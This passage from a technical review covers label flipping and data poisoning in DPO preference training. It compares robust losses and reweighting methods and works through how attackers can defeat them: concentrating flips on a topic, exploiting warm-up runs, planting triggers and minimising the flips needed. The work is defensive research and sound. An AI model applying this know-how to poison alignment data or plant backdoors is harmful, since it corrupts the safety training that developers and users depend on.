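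Dropping hard pairs can also hurt performance. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after DPO on all the data but 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Adding the next 10% of pairs raised the score to 28.6%. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the researchers also blame the loss of mathematical examples.

### Reversing labels or removing pairs

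In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) got a better result from reversing labels. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in a data set, then reversed every label where the model scored the rejected answer above the preferred one. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data set used in many of the poisoning experiments, and 20% in TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. They trained a 3B model by DPO on each data set with and without the reversals, and compared its answers with those of the starting model. Reversing the labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR.

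With about 4,000 test prompts per data set, the choice of prompts could explain the second gain, but the first is too large for that. Xu and colleagues infer that they corrected more labels than they made wrong. That is plausible for HH-RLHF, but the gain could also arise because reversing every label that departs from the general pattern makes the data more consistent. A small model may learn more easily from consistent data, even where the minority labels were legitimate.

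A similar test gave the opposite result. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including one that also relies on reward models trained on the data set itself. On HH-RLHF, reversing the suspect labels lowered the average score of a Llama 3 8B model's answers from 6.00 to 5.25, while removing the same kind of pairs raised it to 6.33. The two studies used different models and judges, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

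Removal did better than reversal in most of Yeh and Li's comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, they flagged pairs whose labels conflicted with the scores from a majority of six outside reward models. Removing these pairs raised the average score from 6.32 to 8.48, and reversing them lowered it to 3.18. One reason is that the opposite of a suspect label isn't always right. If both answers are harmful, for example, reversing the label teaches the model to prefer the other harmful answer. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from another data set, they found many vague prompts that had led to poor answers, and some correct labels.

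Reversing a label works best when an attacker has flipped a clear-cut pair, because it restores the original label. But a developer who reverses every surprising label also makes some correct labels false.

### How many ordinary labels are wrong

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) checked labels in HH-RLHF more directly in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. They used a 9B Qwen model to find suspicious pairs, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each one with a similar pair that seemed to contradict it. Gemini found fault with about 15% of randomly chosen pairs and about 35% of the pairs whose labels were most surprising to the Qwen model, which typically gave those labels a probability of only 2.5%. Gemini still accepted about two thirds of the most surprising labels.

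Selecting pairs by surprise also missed many errors. Another group of pairs had nearly the same error rate, but each label looked unremarkable by itself and seemed wrong only when compared with the labels of similar pairs. Filters that scored each pair separately missed more than 99% of this group.

The errors remained surprising during training. Song and colleagues trained the Qwen model by DPO for one pass through the data, about 1,250 steps. At step 100, the loss on confirmed errors was almost the same as on clean pairs. By step 1,200, it was 0.96 on the errors and 0.54 on clean pairs, and the margin was positive on only 41% of the errors, compared with 71% of clean pairs. A rule that favours negative margins would give these ordinary mistakes extra weight for most of the run.

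Natural errors may do only modest damage under ordinary DPO. Song and colleagues repaired or deleted about 3,900 confirmed errors, 2.4% of the data, and retrained the model. The share of test pairs that the model ranked as labeled rose from 68.5% to 69.0%, based on one training run for each version of the data.

Whether a pair counts as an error depends heavily on the judge. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the HH-RLHF test set, but the other two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, both agreed on only 38 of them. Human annotators are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each annotator gave to similar prompts. The typical annotator's scores conflicted on more than half of the similar pairs in one data set and about a third in another. Some apparent errors may therefore come from people who have no settled preference.

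A reasonable working error rate for human-labelled data is 20%, which is between Gemini's 15% and the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that Xu and colleagues reversed. A stricter standard, such as agreement among several judges, could lower it to a few percent.

### What ambiguous pairs can teach

Pang and colleagues defend ambiguous pairs rather than surprising ones. They confirmed that DPO does worse on ambiguous pairs than on clear ones, but argue that the training method is at fault. Their alternative, MixDPO, uses DPO on the clear pairs, then supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the ambiguous pairs. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-corrected win rate from 9.4% to 14.4%.

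The benefit was limited to roughly the most ambiguous tenth of the data. Extending imitation to about half of the pairs reduced the win rate to 3.8%, roughly the starting model's level. This result is compatible with the evidence against surprising pairs, because if two answers are about equally good, imitating either one is reasonable and a wrong label matters little.

However, imitation could make some attacks easier. In the BenchDoor experiments described earlier, supervised fine-tuning planted the attacker's behaviour far more reliably than DPO did. An attacker who knew that a developer used MixDPO could inject pairs with similar ratings and put the target behaviour in the chosen answers. Nobody appears to have tested this attack.

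A pair can also be hard because of its prompt. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, sorted UltraFeedback by how complex the prompt was and how clearly the two answers differed in quality. The two measures were almost uncorrelated. An ordinary DPO model's win rate was 22.2 points lower on complex prompts with similar answers than on simple prompts with clearly different ones. Among pairs with equally distinct answers, prompt complexity changed the win rate by up to 15 points. A rule that reacts to poor performance will therefore pick out many pairs that are hard for reasons unrelated to the label.

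### Poison that starts out badly misranked

An older result suggests that training on a flipped label might not change which answer the model is more likely to write. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B by DPO on HH-RLHF. They called a pair misranked if the model gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the misranked pairs when held-out loss was lowest.

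A pair can be misranked without being surprising, because even a badly misranked pair starts with a DPO margin of zero. Suppose the reference model gives a refusal a log-probability 50 higher than that of a harmful answer, and an attacker labels the harmful answer as chosen. To reverse the ranking, training has to shift the difference by 50. With β at 0.1, that shift produces a margin of 5 and a loss below 0.007, which agrees with a theorem by Chen and colleagues. But the pair's gradient weight falls as the margin grows and is under 0.01 at a margin of 5, so training almost stops acting on the pair before the ranking changes.

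Lowering β on such a pair could help the attacker in a long training run, because the pull starts weaker but lasts longer. At a β of 0.03, the same shift requires a margin of only 1.5, and a model trained on this pair alone would reverse the ranking in about a third as many steps as at 0.1.

Badly misranked poison can still be harmful despite these results, since Pathmanathan and colleagues' strongest attack relied on labels that a clean model found least likely. A backdoor only has to make some harmful answer likely enough when the trigger is present, not the particular one in a training pair. A long answer can also have a low total probability because of its length, so a misranked pair doesn't necessarily reflect a strong preference for refusing. Chen and colleagues' result is better evidence about how DPO handles individual pairs than about whether an attack will succeed.

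### How much of the surprising tail is poison

Suppose a data set has 100,000 pairs and an attacker has flipped the labels on 500 of them (0.5%). Of the other 99,500 labels, 20% are wrong by accident. A developer computes every pair's margin with a model that has not learned the attack, and flags the pairs whose margins fall below a cut-off.

The percentages in the table are assumed, not measured. Flipped pairs are the most likely to fall below the cut-off, because the attacker chose clear-cut comparisons. Ordinary errors fall below it less often, since many involve answers of similar quality. A small share of correct labels also falls below it, because the model is sometimes wrong.

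| | In the data | Flagged by a loose cut-off | Flagged by a strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 500 | 450 (90%) | 300 (60%) |
| Ordinary errors | 19,900 | 5,970 (30%) | 995 (5%) |
| Correct labels | 79,600 | 7,960 (10%) | 796 (1%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 14,380 | 2,091 |
| Poison's share | 0.5% | 3.1% | 14.3% |

With the loose cut-off, about 45% of the flagged labels are wrong, a somewhat higher share than in Song and colleagues' most surprising group. But only one flagged pair in 32 is poisoned, so nearly all of them would be false alarms for someone searching for the attack.

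Even a perfect detector of wrong labels would not solve this, because only 2.5% of the 20,400 wrong labels it flagged would be poisoned. Lowering the natural error rate from 20% to 3% would not help much either. Poisoned pairs would make up only 4.1% of those below the loose cut-off, because correctly labelled pairs that the model gets wrong would still outnumber them.

The strict cut-off does better because the attacker prefers clear-cut pairs. How much better depends on how many ordinary errors are equally blatant. Honest annotators' mistakes on close comparisons would rarely fall below the strict cut-off, but some of their mistakes are blatant. Song and colleagues found ordinary HH-RLHF pairs in which the annotator had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal, which is exactly the kind of pair an attacker produces by flipping safety labels.

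The attack is hard to detect from the overall error rate, which rises only from 20% to 20.4%. An auditor who checked 1,000 random pairs would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and would rarely know the normal rate precisely enough to notice the change. A trigger is easier to spot if the auditor looks for repeated phrases, because in this example it would appear in 3.1% of the loosely flagged pairs but only 0.5% of the whole data set. That check would not find an attack without a trigger.

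All of this assumes that the model computing the margins is clean. The validation-loss method does not guarantee this, because a random split puts about half of the poisoned pairs into each training half. If the poisoned pairs in one half are enough to teach a model the backdoor, those in the other half will look easy.

False alarms matter less to a developer who only wants to weaken an attack. Removing every pair below the strict cut-off would discard about 2% of the data and leave 200 poisoned pairs, or 0.2%. That might be enough to make the attack fail, since Pathmanathan and colleagues' selected poison had little effect at 0.1% and worked at 0.5%.

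## Robust weighting under random label noise

Deleting suspect pairs is the crudest way to limit the effect of wrong labels. Other methods keep every pair but change how strongly, or in which direction, each one moves the model. Researchers have mostly tested these methods by flipping between 10% and 40% of labels at random. Most attackers could control far fewer labels, but the flips they choose do more damage per pair than random ones.

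### Corrections for a known flip rate

The oldest methods need one number, the share of labels assumed to be wrong. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, calls this share ε and trains on a blend of each label and its opposite:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}}(m) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

The resulting gradient weight is σ(−*m*) − ε, which is DPO's weight minus a constant. With ε at 10%, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2, and above that, training pushes the margin back down. This limits the model's confidence in any label, but it does not single out suspect labels. A flipped pair at a margin of −4 still has a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.98 under DPO.

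The 2024 method rDPO uses the assumed rate, *q*, to construct a loss that is right on average. Suppose chance flips each label with probability *q*. A pair whose true margin is *m* then shows up with margin *m* in a share 1 − *q* of cases and with margin −*m* in the rest. If ℓ is the DPO loss, the corrected loss *L* has to satisfy

$$(1-q)L(m) + qL(-m) = \ell(m),$$

and the same equation with *m* and −*m* exchanged. Solving the two together gives

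$$L_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-q)\,\ell(m) - q\,\ell(-m)}{1-2q}.$$

The rDPO weight given earlier simplifies to σ(−*m*) + *q*/(1−2*q*), so rDPO adds a constant to σ(−*m*), whereas cDPO subtracts one. Because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, the added constants have a net effect that exactly cancels the flipped labels' average effect on the gradient.

Suppose everyone would choose the bleach warning, but 20% of the labels are reversed at random. DPO settles where the model gives the dangerous answer a probability of 20%. Given the correct error rate, cDPO settles at 32%, while rDPO keeps pushing the probability towards zero. cDPO therefore leaves the right answer with a lower probability than plain DPO does.

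Most experiments agree with this ranking. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports tests on a 1.5B Qwen model that compared each method with DPO trained on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO won 34.5% of comparisons, cDPO 29.9% and rDPO 40.0%, although cDPO and rDPO were given the true flip rate. Liang and colleagues found cDPO even weaker on Mistral 7B. As the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%, its win rate against a fixed older model fell from 76% to 59%, while DPO's fell from 91% to 83%. They also point out that rDPO cancels the noise only if *q* exactly matches the true flip rate, which a developer rarely knows.

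### Random flips and chosen flips

The derivation of rDPO assumes that every pair is equally likely to be flipped. An attacker can break this assumption by concentrating the flips on one topic. If a share ρ of that topic's labels are flipped, and honest annotators would all have agreed, rDPO settles where the probability of the attacker's answer is

$$\rho + (2\rho-1)\frac{q}{1-2q},$$

or at 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. The first term is what DPO would learn. The second is rDPO's correction, which helps when ρ is below one half and hurts when it is above.

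For example, suppose 60 of 10,000 pairs are about mixing household chemicals and the attacker flips 48 of them. The flipped pairs are under 0.5% of the data but 80% of the pairs on that topic. DPO would give the dangerous answer a probability of 80%, and rDPO with *q* at 5% would give it 83%. With *q* at 20%, rDPO would drive the probability to 100%, because it would treat the 12 honest labels as the errors.

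A trigger makes this worse because every pair that contains it may be flipped. DPO gives these pairs less weight once the model has learned the backdoor, but rDPO's constant term keeps reinforcing it. In the *PoisonBench* attacks described earlier, rDPO did little better than DPO.

Random flips are less harmful because correctly labelled pairs on similar prompts contradict them. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, worked out how far this protection goes. They represent prompts as two clusters of points on a high-dimensional sphere, with a different answer being correct in each cluster, and analyse the early steps of training. With *N* pairs and clusters of tightness κ, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays close to zero as long as the flip rate is below

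$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\kappa}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

The square root is 0.21 for 100 pairs and 0.03 for 10,000. With plenty of clearly separated data, a model can therefore rank answers correctly even when nearly half the labels are wrong. The result also covers annotators who err more often on close comparisons, but not someone who chooses which labels are wrong.

It does not cover long training either, where the protection weakens. In Liang and colleagues' tests with 20% of labels flipped, a Mistral model trained by DPO to summarise Reddit posts won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three. The win rate probably fell because the model began to memorise individual wrong labels.

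Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* show the difference between random and patterned flips most clearly. They use a simple linear model with a known true preference direction and measure the angle between it and the direction each method learned. With random flips, rDPO cut the overall error from DPO's 0.63 to 0.41 by restoring the strength of the preference, but the angle stayed at 0.38.

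The researchers then tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference. DPO's angle rose to 0.59, compared with 0.15 for training on the true labels, and the best of the six robust methods tested reduced it only to 0.57. None of these methods did much to prevent a change in the direction of the preference, which is what an attacker wants.

### Losses that discount strong disagreement

A symmetric loss needs no estimate of the flip rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(*m*) + ℓ(−*m*) always equals the same constant *K*. If chance flips a share *q* of the labels, the average loss becomes

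$$(1-q)\,\ell(m) + q\,\ell(-m) = (1-2q)\,\ell(m) + qK.$$

This is the clean loss, scaled down and shifted by a constant, so for any *q* below one half the same model minimizes both. Nishimori and colleagues also prove that training improves the model if the learned rewards rank answers correctly, even when their sizes are wrong.

The simplest smooth example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−*m*). Its gradient weight is σ(*m*)σ(−*m*), which peaks at a margin of zero and falls off equally on both sides. In the running example, 0.5% of pairs are flipped, and the margins are +4 for clean pairs and −4 for flipped ones. Both kinds of pair get the same weight, so the flipped pairs supply 0.5% of the total, compared with 22% under DPO.

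Symmetric losses are no safer than rDPO once most labels on a topic are false. They train the model to prefer whichever answer has the majority of labels, so the 48 flipped labels in the chemicals example would again produce a complete preference for the dangerous answer.

Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, combines the sigmoid loss with a smaller amount of the DPO loss. The parameter α controls the mix, and they set it to 14 in their main experiments. At that value, the poison's share in the running example is about 2%. The table compares several weight curves, including those of the focal factor, which gives more weight to surprising pairs, and RW-DPO, from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*.

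| Rule | Margin −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1−*p*)<sup>γ</sup>, γ = 1 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| cDPO, ε = 10% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| rDPO, *q* = 10% | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| RW-DPO | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

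*Gradient weights computed from the formulas. For RW-DPO, the values are for the first update after ordinary DPO, assuming that margins have a typical spread of 2.*

As a pair becomes more surprising, its weight keeps rising or levels off under the first four rules, but rises and then falls under the last three. The focal factor and the sigmoid loss therefore bend DPO's weight curve in opposite directions, and a developer who adopted the focal factor to learn more from hard pairs would undo the protection that robust losses provide.

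ROPO changes the loss and, between rounds of training, also removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. The model then writes new answers to the prompts from those pairs, and ROPO treats the original answers as better than the new ones. If a removed pair was poisoned, this could bring the harmful answer back as a chosen one. But ROPO keeps only the new pair with the lowest loss, and if the model still tends to refuse, that would usually be the pair with the refusal as its chosen answer.

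With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate on Reddit summaries with Llama 2 7B fell from 56.8% to 35.2%, while ROPO's stayed at 79%. ROPO also led by 22 points with no added flips, so much of its advantage must come from something other than robustness to flips, such as the extra answers. In an ablation on Mistral 7B with 40% flips, changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the extra answers lowered it slightly to 87.7%. The loss accounts for about two thirds of the gain in these figures, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part.

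The final version of their paper, published in 2025, adds four more realistic kinds of noise and reports that ROPO beat every other method under all of them. ROPO did less well in Cho and colleagues' tests of PLC-DPO, where its win rate against DPO averaged 46.7% across 57 combinations of model, data and benchmark, with a low of 12.7%.

γ-PO, which sets a target margin for each pair, offers less protection than ROPO because its weight curve never decreases. In the same researchers' tests with 30% of labels flipped, γ-PO won 31% of comparisons against clean DPO, while ROPO won 57%.

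### Estimating which labels are wrong

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO try to judge each label separately. PLC-DPO first converts a pair's margin to a standard score *z* by subtracting the running average and dividing by the running standard deviation. It then computes three scores:

$$s_{\text{clean}} = a_1 + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad s_{\text{flipped}} = a_2 - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad s_{\text{tie}} = a_3 - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}.$$

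The constants *a* represent initial assumptions, and the τ settings control how quickly the scores respond to *z*. A softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. These shares determine how much the pair trains the model towards its label, towards the opposite label, or towards no preference.

Subtracting the average creates a problem already seen in β-DPO's per-pair formula. If the average margin is 4, a clean pair with a margin of +1 has a negative *z*, which counts as evidence of a flip even though the model agrees with the label.

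RW-DPO does not subtract the average. It gives each pair a reliability *w* between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the observed label at

$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m).$$

At *w* = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at ½ the pair has no influence, and at 0 the model trains on the opposite label. A penalty keeps *w* at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label clearly enough. Even a modest reduction in *w* can have a large effect. In the table, lowering *w* from 1 to 0.66 for a pair at −4 cuts its gradient weight from 0.98 to 0.02. The formula now allows a 34% chance that the label is wrong, so a strong contradiction between the model and the label is no longer very unlikely.

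On the 1.5B model, RW-DPO won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons against clean DPO with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, respectively. The apparent improvement with more flips is within the variation between runs. PLC-DPO did equally well, averaging 54.0% to RW-DPO's 54.1%.

These scores are weak evidence of whether either method found the flipped labels. The researchers had recorded which labels they flipped, so they could check where each method's corrections went. Between 26% and 51% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs. PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly, so at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of it, as expected by chance. Both methods also beat clean DPO when no labels were flipped, with 52.8% and 53.8%. Much of their success could come from a general softening of the training signal, which would not necessarily stop an attack.

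Cho and colleagues found better discrimination in their own tests. With 20% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO gave a flipped pair a higher flip score than an unflipped one in 73% of comparisons. But with only 5% flipped, it put about 27% of its total weight on the "flipped" state. Much of that weight therefore fell on labels that had not been flipped, though some of those may have been wrong to begin with.

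RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 12% of the others. At these rates, if 0.5% of 100,000 pairs were poisoned, it would flag about 150 of the 500 poisoned pairs and about 12,000 others. An attacker's flips of clear-cut pairs should be easier to find than random flips. In linear simulations with only clear-cut pairs flipped, RW-DPO caught 95% of the flipped pairs and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the rest, while PLC-DPO caught 99% and wrongly flagged 15%. However, the simulated model had exactly the right form for the data, and a language model's margins are much less reliable.

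No method can reliably tell flipped labels from correct ones on ambiguous pairs. Even when the true margin *d* is known, and flipped and correct labels are equally common, the best possible test misjudges a single label with probability 1/(1+e<sup>|*d*|</sup>). This is 2% at a margin of 4 but 48% at 0.1. The same limit makes it hard to detect attacks built from ambiguous pairs, like the one that made answers longer.

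### Weights from other signals

Three methods from 2026 look beyond the size of a pair's margin. GAPO, which Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, introduced, tests how fragile the margin is. For each batch, it makes a temporary copy of the model and shifts the copy slightly in the direction that lowers the batch's average margin fastest. The drop in pair *i*'s margin between the model and the copy is its anchor gap, Γ<sub>i</sub>, and the pair's weight is

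$$w_i = \beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\,\Gamma_i),$$

where γ is a fixed target. A pair whose margin collapses gets less weight. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time each step takes.

When 20% of labels were flipped at random, GAPO gave flipped pairs 16.9% less weight on average by the end of the first pass. It detected flips only weakly, since 30.1% of the fifth of pairs it discounted most were flipped, compared with 20% of all pairs. A 16.9% discount alone would make a poisoning rate of 0.5% act like 0.42%. The larger difference from DPO is that GAPO's weight does not rise when a pair contradicts the model.

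GAPO's benefit for answer quality was also small. Mistral 7B, trained with those label flips, scored 27.8% with GAPO on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 test, compared with 25.1% with SimPO and 27.4% with Dr.DPO, a method that hedges against the worst plausible noise.

A test with patterned noise is more relevant to poisoning. Cho and colleagues flipped labels according to answer length to create a bias towards short answers. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr.DPO ranked test pairs less accurately than plain DPO, while GAPO remained the most accurate method, so success against random flips need not carry over to patterned ones. But overall accuracy does not measure whether the model learned to write shorter answers, which is what an attacker would care about.

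Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small second network to weight each preference pair. Its inputs are the sum of the two answers' implicit rewards and the difference between them (the margin). Earlier methods of this kind needed a set of trusted labels to train the second network. Qu and colleagues instead translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and train the second network to produce weights that lead the main model to prefer the same answer for both versions.

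On Reddit summaries with 20% of labels flipped, unflipped pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On Anthropic's dialogue data with 40% flipped, the average weights barely differed, at 0.52 and 0.50. The method won 62% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same corrupted summary data and lost 14%.

Qu and colleagues also tried a fixed weight, σ(*m*), in place of the learned one. Multiplied by DPO's own weight, this gives σ(*m*)σ(−*m*), the weight curve of the sigmoid loss. The fixed weight achieved at least 70% of the learned method's net wins in all six settings and matched the learned method in two. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving surprising pairs less weight, which requires no second network.

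Translation might help against some backdoors, because it could remove an odd trigger word and expose the change in the model's preference. An ordinary sentence used as a trigger would probably survive translation. The experiments used only random label flips, so this is a guess.

PORT works on tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, argue that a bad answer can contain good sentences, so one weight per pair is too crude. For each position *t* in the two answers, PORT ranks the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens among all tokens in the batch. The weight is

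$$w_t = 1.5\,\exp\!\big(-0.3\,(F_{\text{rejected},t} - F_{\text{chosen},t})\big),$$

where *F* is a percentile rank between 0 and 1. A position counts for less if the model finds the rejected token much more likely than the chosen one. The weights can range only from 1.1 to 2.0, so even the most suspect position keeps more than half the weight of the most trusted.

With 30% of labels flipped, PORT raised Llama 2 7B's win rate on a set of general instructions to 67.6%, from 56.8% under DPO. Part of this gain may simply come from a larger effective β. The weights average about 1.5 and multiply β inside the loss, so PORT resembles DPO with β raised by half. Comparing PORT with DPO at that higher β would show how much the token weights themselves contribute.

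The same experiments are among the few that test a difficulty-adaptive method, β-DPO, on flipped labels. β-DPO did better than DPO throughout. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, 54%, 51% and 47% of answers were safe after training with β-DPO, compared with 45%, 42% and 38% after DPO. The lead did not grow with the flip rate, and β-DPO's filter against unusual margins may account for part of the lead. Still, these results are evidence that not every difficulty-adaptive method makes false labels more harmful.

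### What discounting costs

Methods that use the model's own margins to assess labels need a model that has already learned something about the preferences. RW-DPO starts from a full DPO run on the uncorrected data, and PLC-DPO warms up with plain DPO. When Cho and colleagues removed both the warm-up and a safeguard that limits uncertain corrections, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO fell from 59% to 49%.

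Zhu and colleagues' theory helps explain why. If chance flips a share ε of the labels, their condition for discounting to reduce the error in the average gradient is

$$\varepsilon > \text{average of } \sigma(-m).$$

At the start of training every margin is zero and the average is 0.5, so the condition fails for any flip rate below one half. With 20% flips, it holds once typical margins exceed about 1.4, but at a poisoning rate of 0.5% they must exceed about 5.3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so discounting may help before it is met. But when few labels are wrong, discounting is likely to remove more good signal than bad for much of training.

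An attacker benefits from the warm-up. If the model learns a backdoor during this period, RW-DPO then gives the poisoned pairs full weight, and PLC-DPO treats them as clean. RW-DPO's loss cannot correct this because it has an equally good solution in which every label and every reliability judgment is reversed. The initial DPO run determines which solution RW-DPO finds.

Discounting also reduces the weight of correct labels that the model has not yet learned from. On average this does little harm. With no added label flips, ROPO's loss on its own lowered Mistral 7B's win rate from 90.6% to 89.2%. GAPO's score on the GSM8K mathematics test was 1.5 points below DPO's on one model and 0.5 points above it on another.

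A more serious problem, which averages can hide, is that a robust method may discount needed corrections. Suppose a developer discovers that a model gives dangerous advice about a new drug and adds 200 pairs to correct it. All 200 labels contradict the model's current preferences, so a robust method may treat them as errors, and PLC-DPO may even train the model towards the dangerous answers. The developer would need to exempt these pairs from discounting, which is safe only if the developer knows where they came from.

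People with minority preferences face a similar problem. If 40% of annotators prefer blunt answers and 60% prefer gentle ones, DPO's ideal solution gives the blunt answer a probability of 40%, while the sigmoid loss gives it zero. From the margins alone, a minority that consistently labels one kind of pair differently looks the same as an attacker. Liang and colleagues kept some of the DPO loss in ROPO partly to avoid discriminating against minorities. They found that a larger share of DPO loss worked better for dialogue and a smaller share worked better for summaries, where people disagree less about what makes a good answer.

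## Proofs and tests against deliberate label flips

A guarantee against an attacker must hold whichever labels the attacker chooses to flip, not just on average over random errors. So far, such guarantees exist only for a simplified version of DPO.

### Why every flip has a fixed effect

Yang and colleagues analyse log-linear models, in which a fixed function ψ turns each prompt-answer pair into a list of numbers (features) and training adjusts only a list of weights, θ. The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(ψ·θ). This is roughly equivalent to freezing a language model and training one final layer to score whole answers.

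Let *v* be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The constants that make the probabilities add up to 1 cancel out, so the margin is

$$m = \beta\, v\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the gradient of the DPO loss is −βσ(−*m*)*v*. Swapping the two answers reverses the signs of both *v* and *m*, so the gradient becomes βσ(*m*)*v*. The flip therefore changes the gradient by

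$$\beta\sigma(m)v + \beta\sigma(-m)v = \beta v,$$

because σ(*m*) and σ(−*m*) always add up to 1. The shift is the same at every point in training, however surprising the flipped label is. In an ordinary language model, the features also change during training. Yang and colleagues show that the shift is then β times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which varies as the model learns.

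The same steps show that if an adaptive rule gives a pair with margin *m* the weight *w*(*m*), a flip shifts the gradient by β*v*[*w*(*m*) + *w*(−*m*)]. The bracketed sum is always 1 under DPO. Under the focal factor (1−*p*)<sup>γ</sup> with γ = 1, it is 0.85 for an ambiguous pair and 1.04 for a pair with a margin of 4. The factor therefore barely changes the direct effect of a flip on the gradient. It is dangerous because the remaining clean pairs lose weight. Under the sigmoid loss, the sum is only 0.04 at a margin of 4, so flipping a clear-cut pair has almost no immediate effect.

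### How many flips an attack needs

Suppose an attacker wants training to end at a particular set of weights, θ†. At that point, the clean data still pull the model away with a total gradient *g*†. The attacker has to find flips whose shifts cancel it:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{flipped}} \beta v_i = -g^\dagger.$$

Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. BMP-A, one of Yang and colleagues' attacks, therefore works greedily, flipping at each step the pair whose shift best aligns with what remains to be cancelled.

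Yang and colleagues limit each answer's feature vector to length 1, so *v* has a length of at most 2 and one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. An exact attack therefore needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. The true number can be much higher if the shifts point in different directions. To cancel a gradient of length 20 with shifts of length 2, an attacker needs 10 flips if they all point the same way, but at least 100 if they are at right angles to each other. Varied data therefore make a model harder to attack.

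Yang and colleagues checked the attack on small samples of the Reddit-based preference data. In one test, they picked 7 of 50 pairs to flip and used the calculated result of those flips as the target. Given only that target, BMP-A found the same seven pairs. The retrained model's probabilities were far from the clean model's, at a distance of 0.224. In similar tests, the distance from the intended target was about 0.012. The tests were set up so that a solution existed, but a real attacker could not count on that.

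An attacker who can add new pairs can introduce feature differences that are not already in the data. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derive bounds on the number of pairs needed to force a chosen behaviour. According to Yang and colleagues, that number grows in proportion to the size of the original data set.

### Making a planned attack cheaper

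Because only the sum of the shifts matters, two different sets of flips can have the same effect. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* uses this to reduce the cost of an existing attack. It treats each label as a probability and lists the attacker's planned changes to those probabilities in a vector *a*. A cheaper list of changes, ζ, is the solution to

$$\min_\zeta \lVert\zeta\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi a,$$

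where the columns of Φ are the pairs' feature differences and every changed probability must stay between 0 and 1. This is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. With *P* = Φ<sup>†</sup>Φ, the projection that keeps only the part of a plan that affects the reward model, the total change in the labels can never fall below

$$\frac{\lVert Pa\rVert_2^2}{\lVert Pa\rVert_\infty}.$$

The constraint has one equation per feature, so the attacker has more freedom when there are many more pairs than features. In simulations, the attacker began to need fewer flips once pairs outnumbered features by about five to one. By the same reasoning, a model with more features takes more flips to attack.

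The researchers then applied the method to the attack that flips 5% of labels to make answers longer. They trained three language models with DPO, including the layers that the theory treats as frozen. The method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF and by 20% to 30% on the larger HH-RLHF, but did not reduce it on a set of 3,820 pairs.

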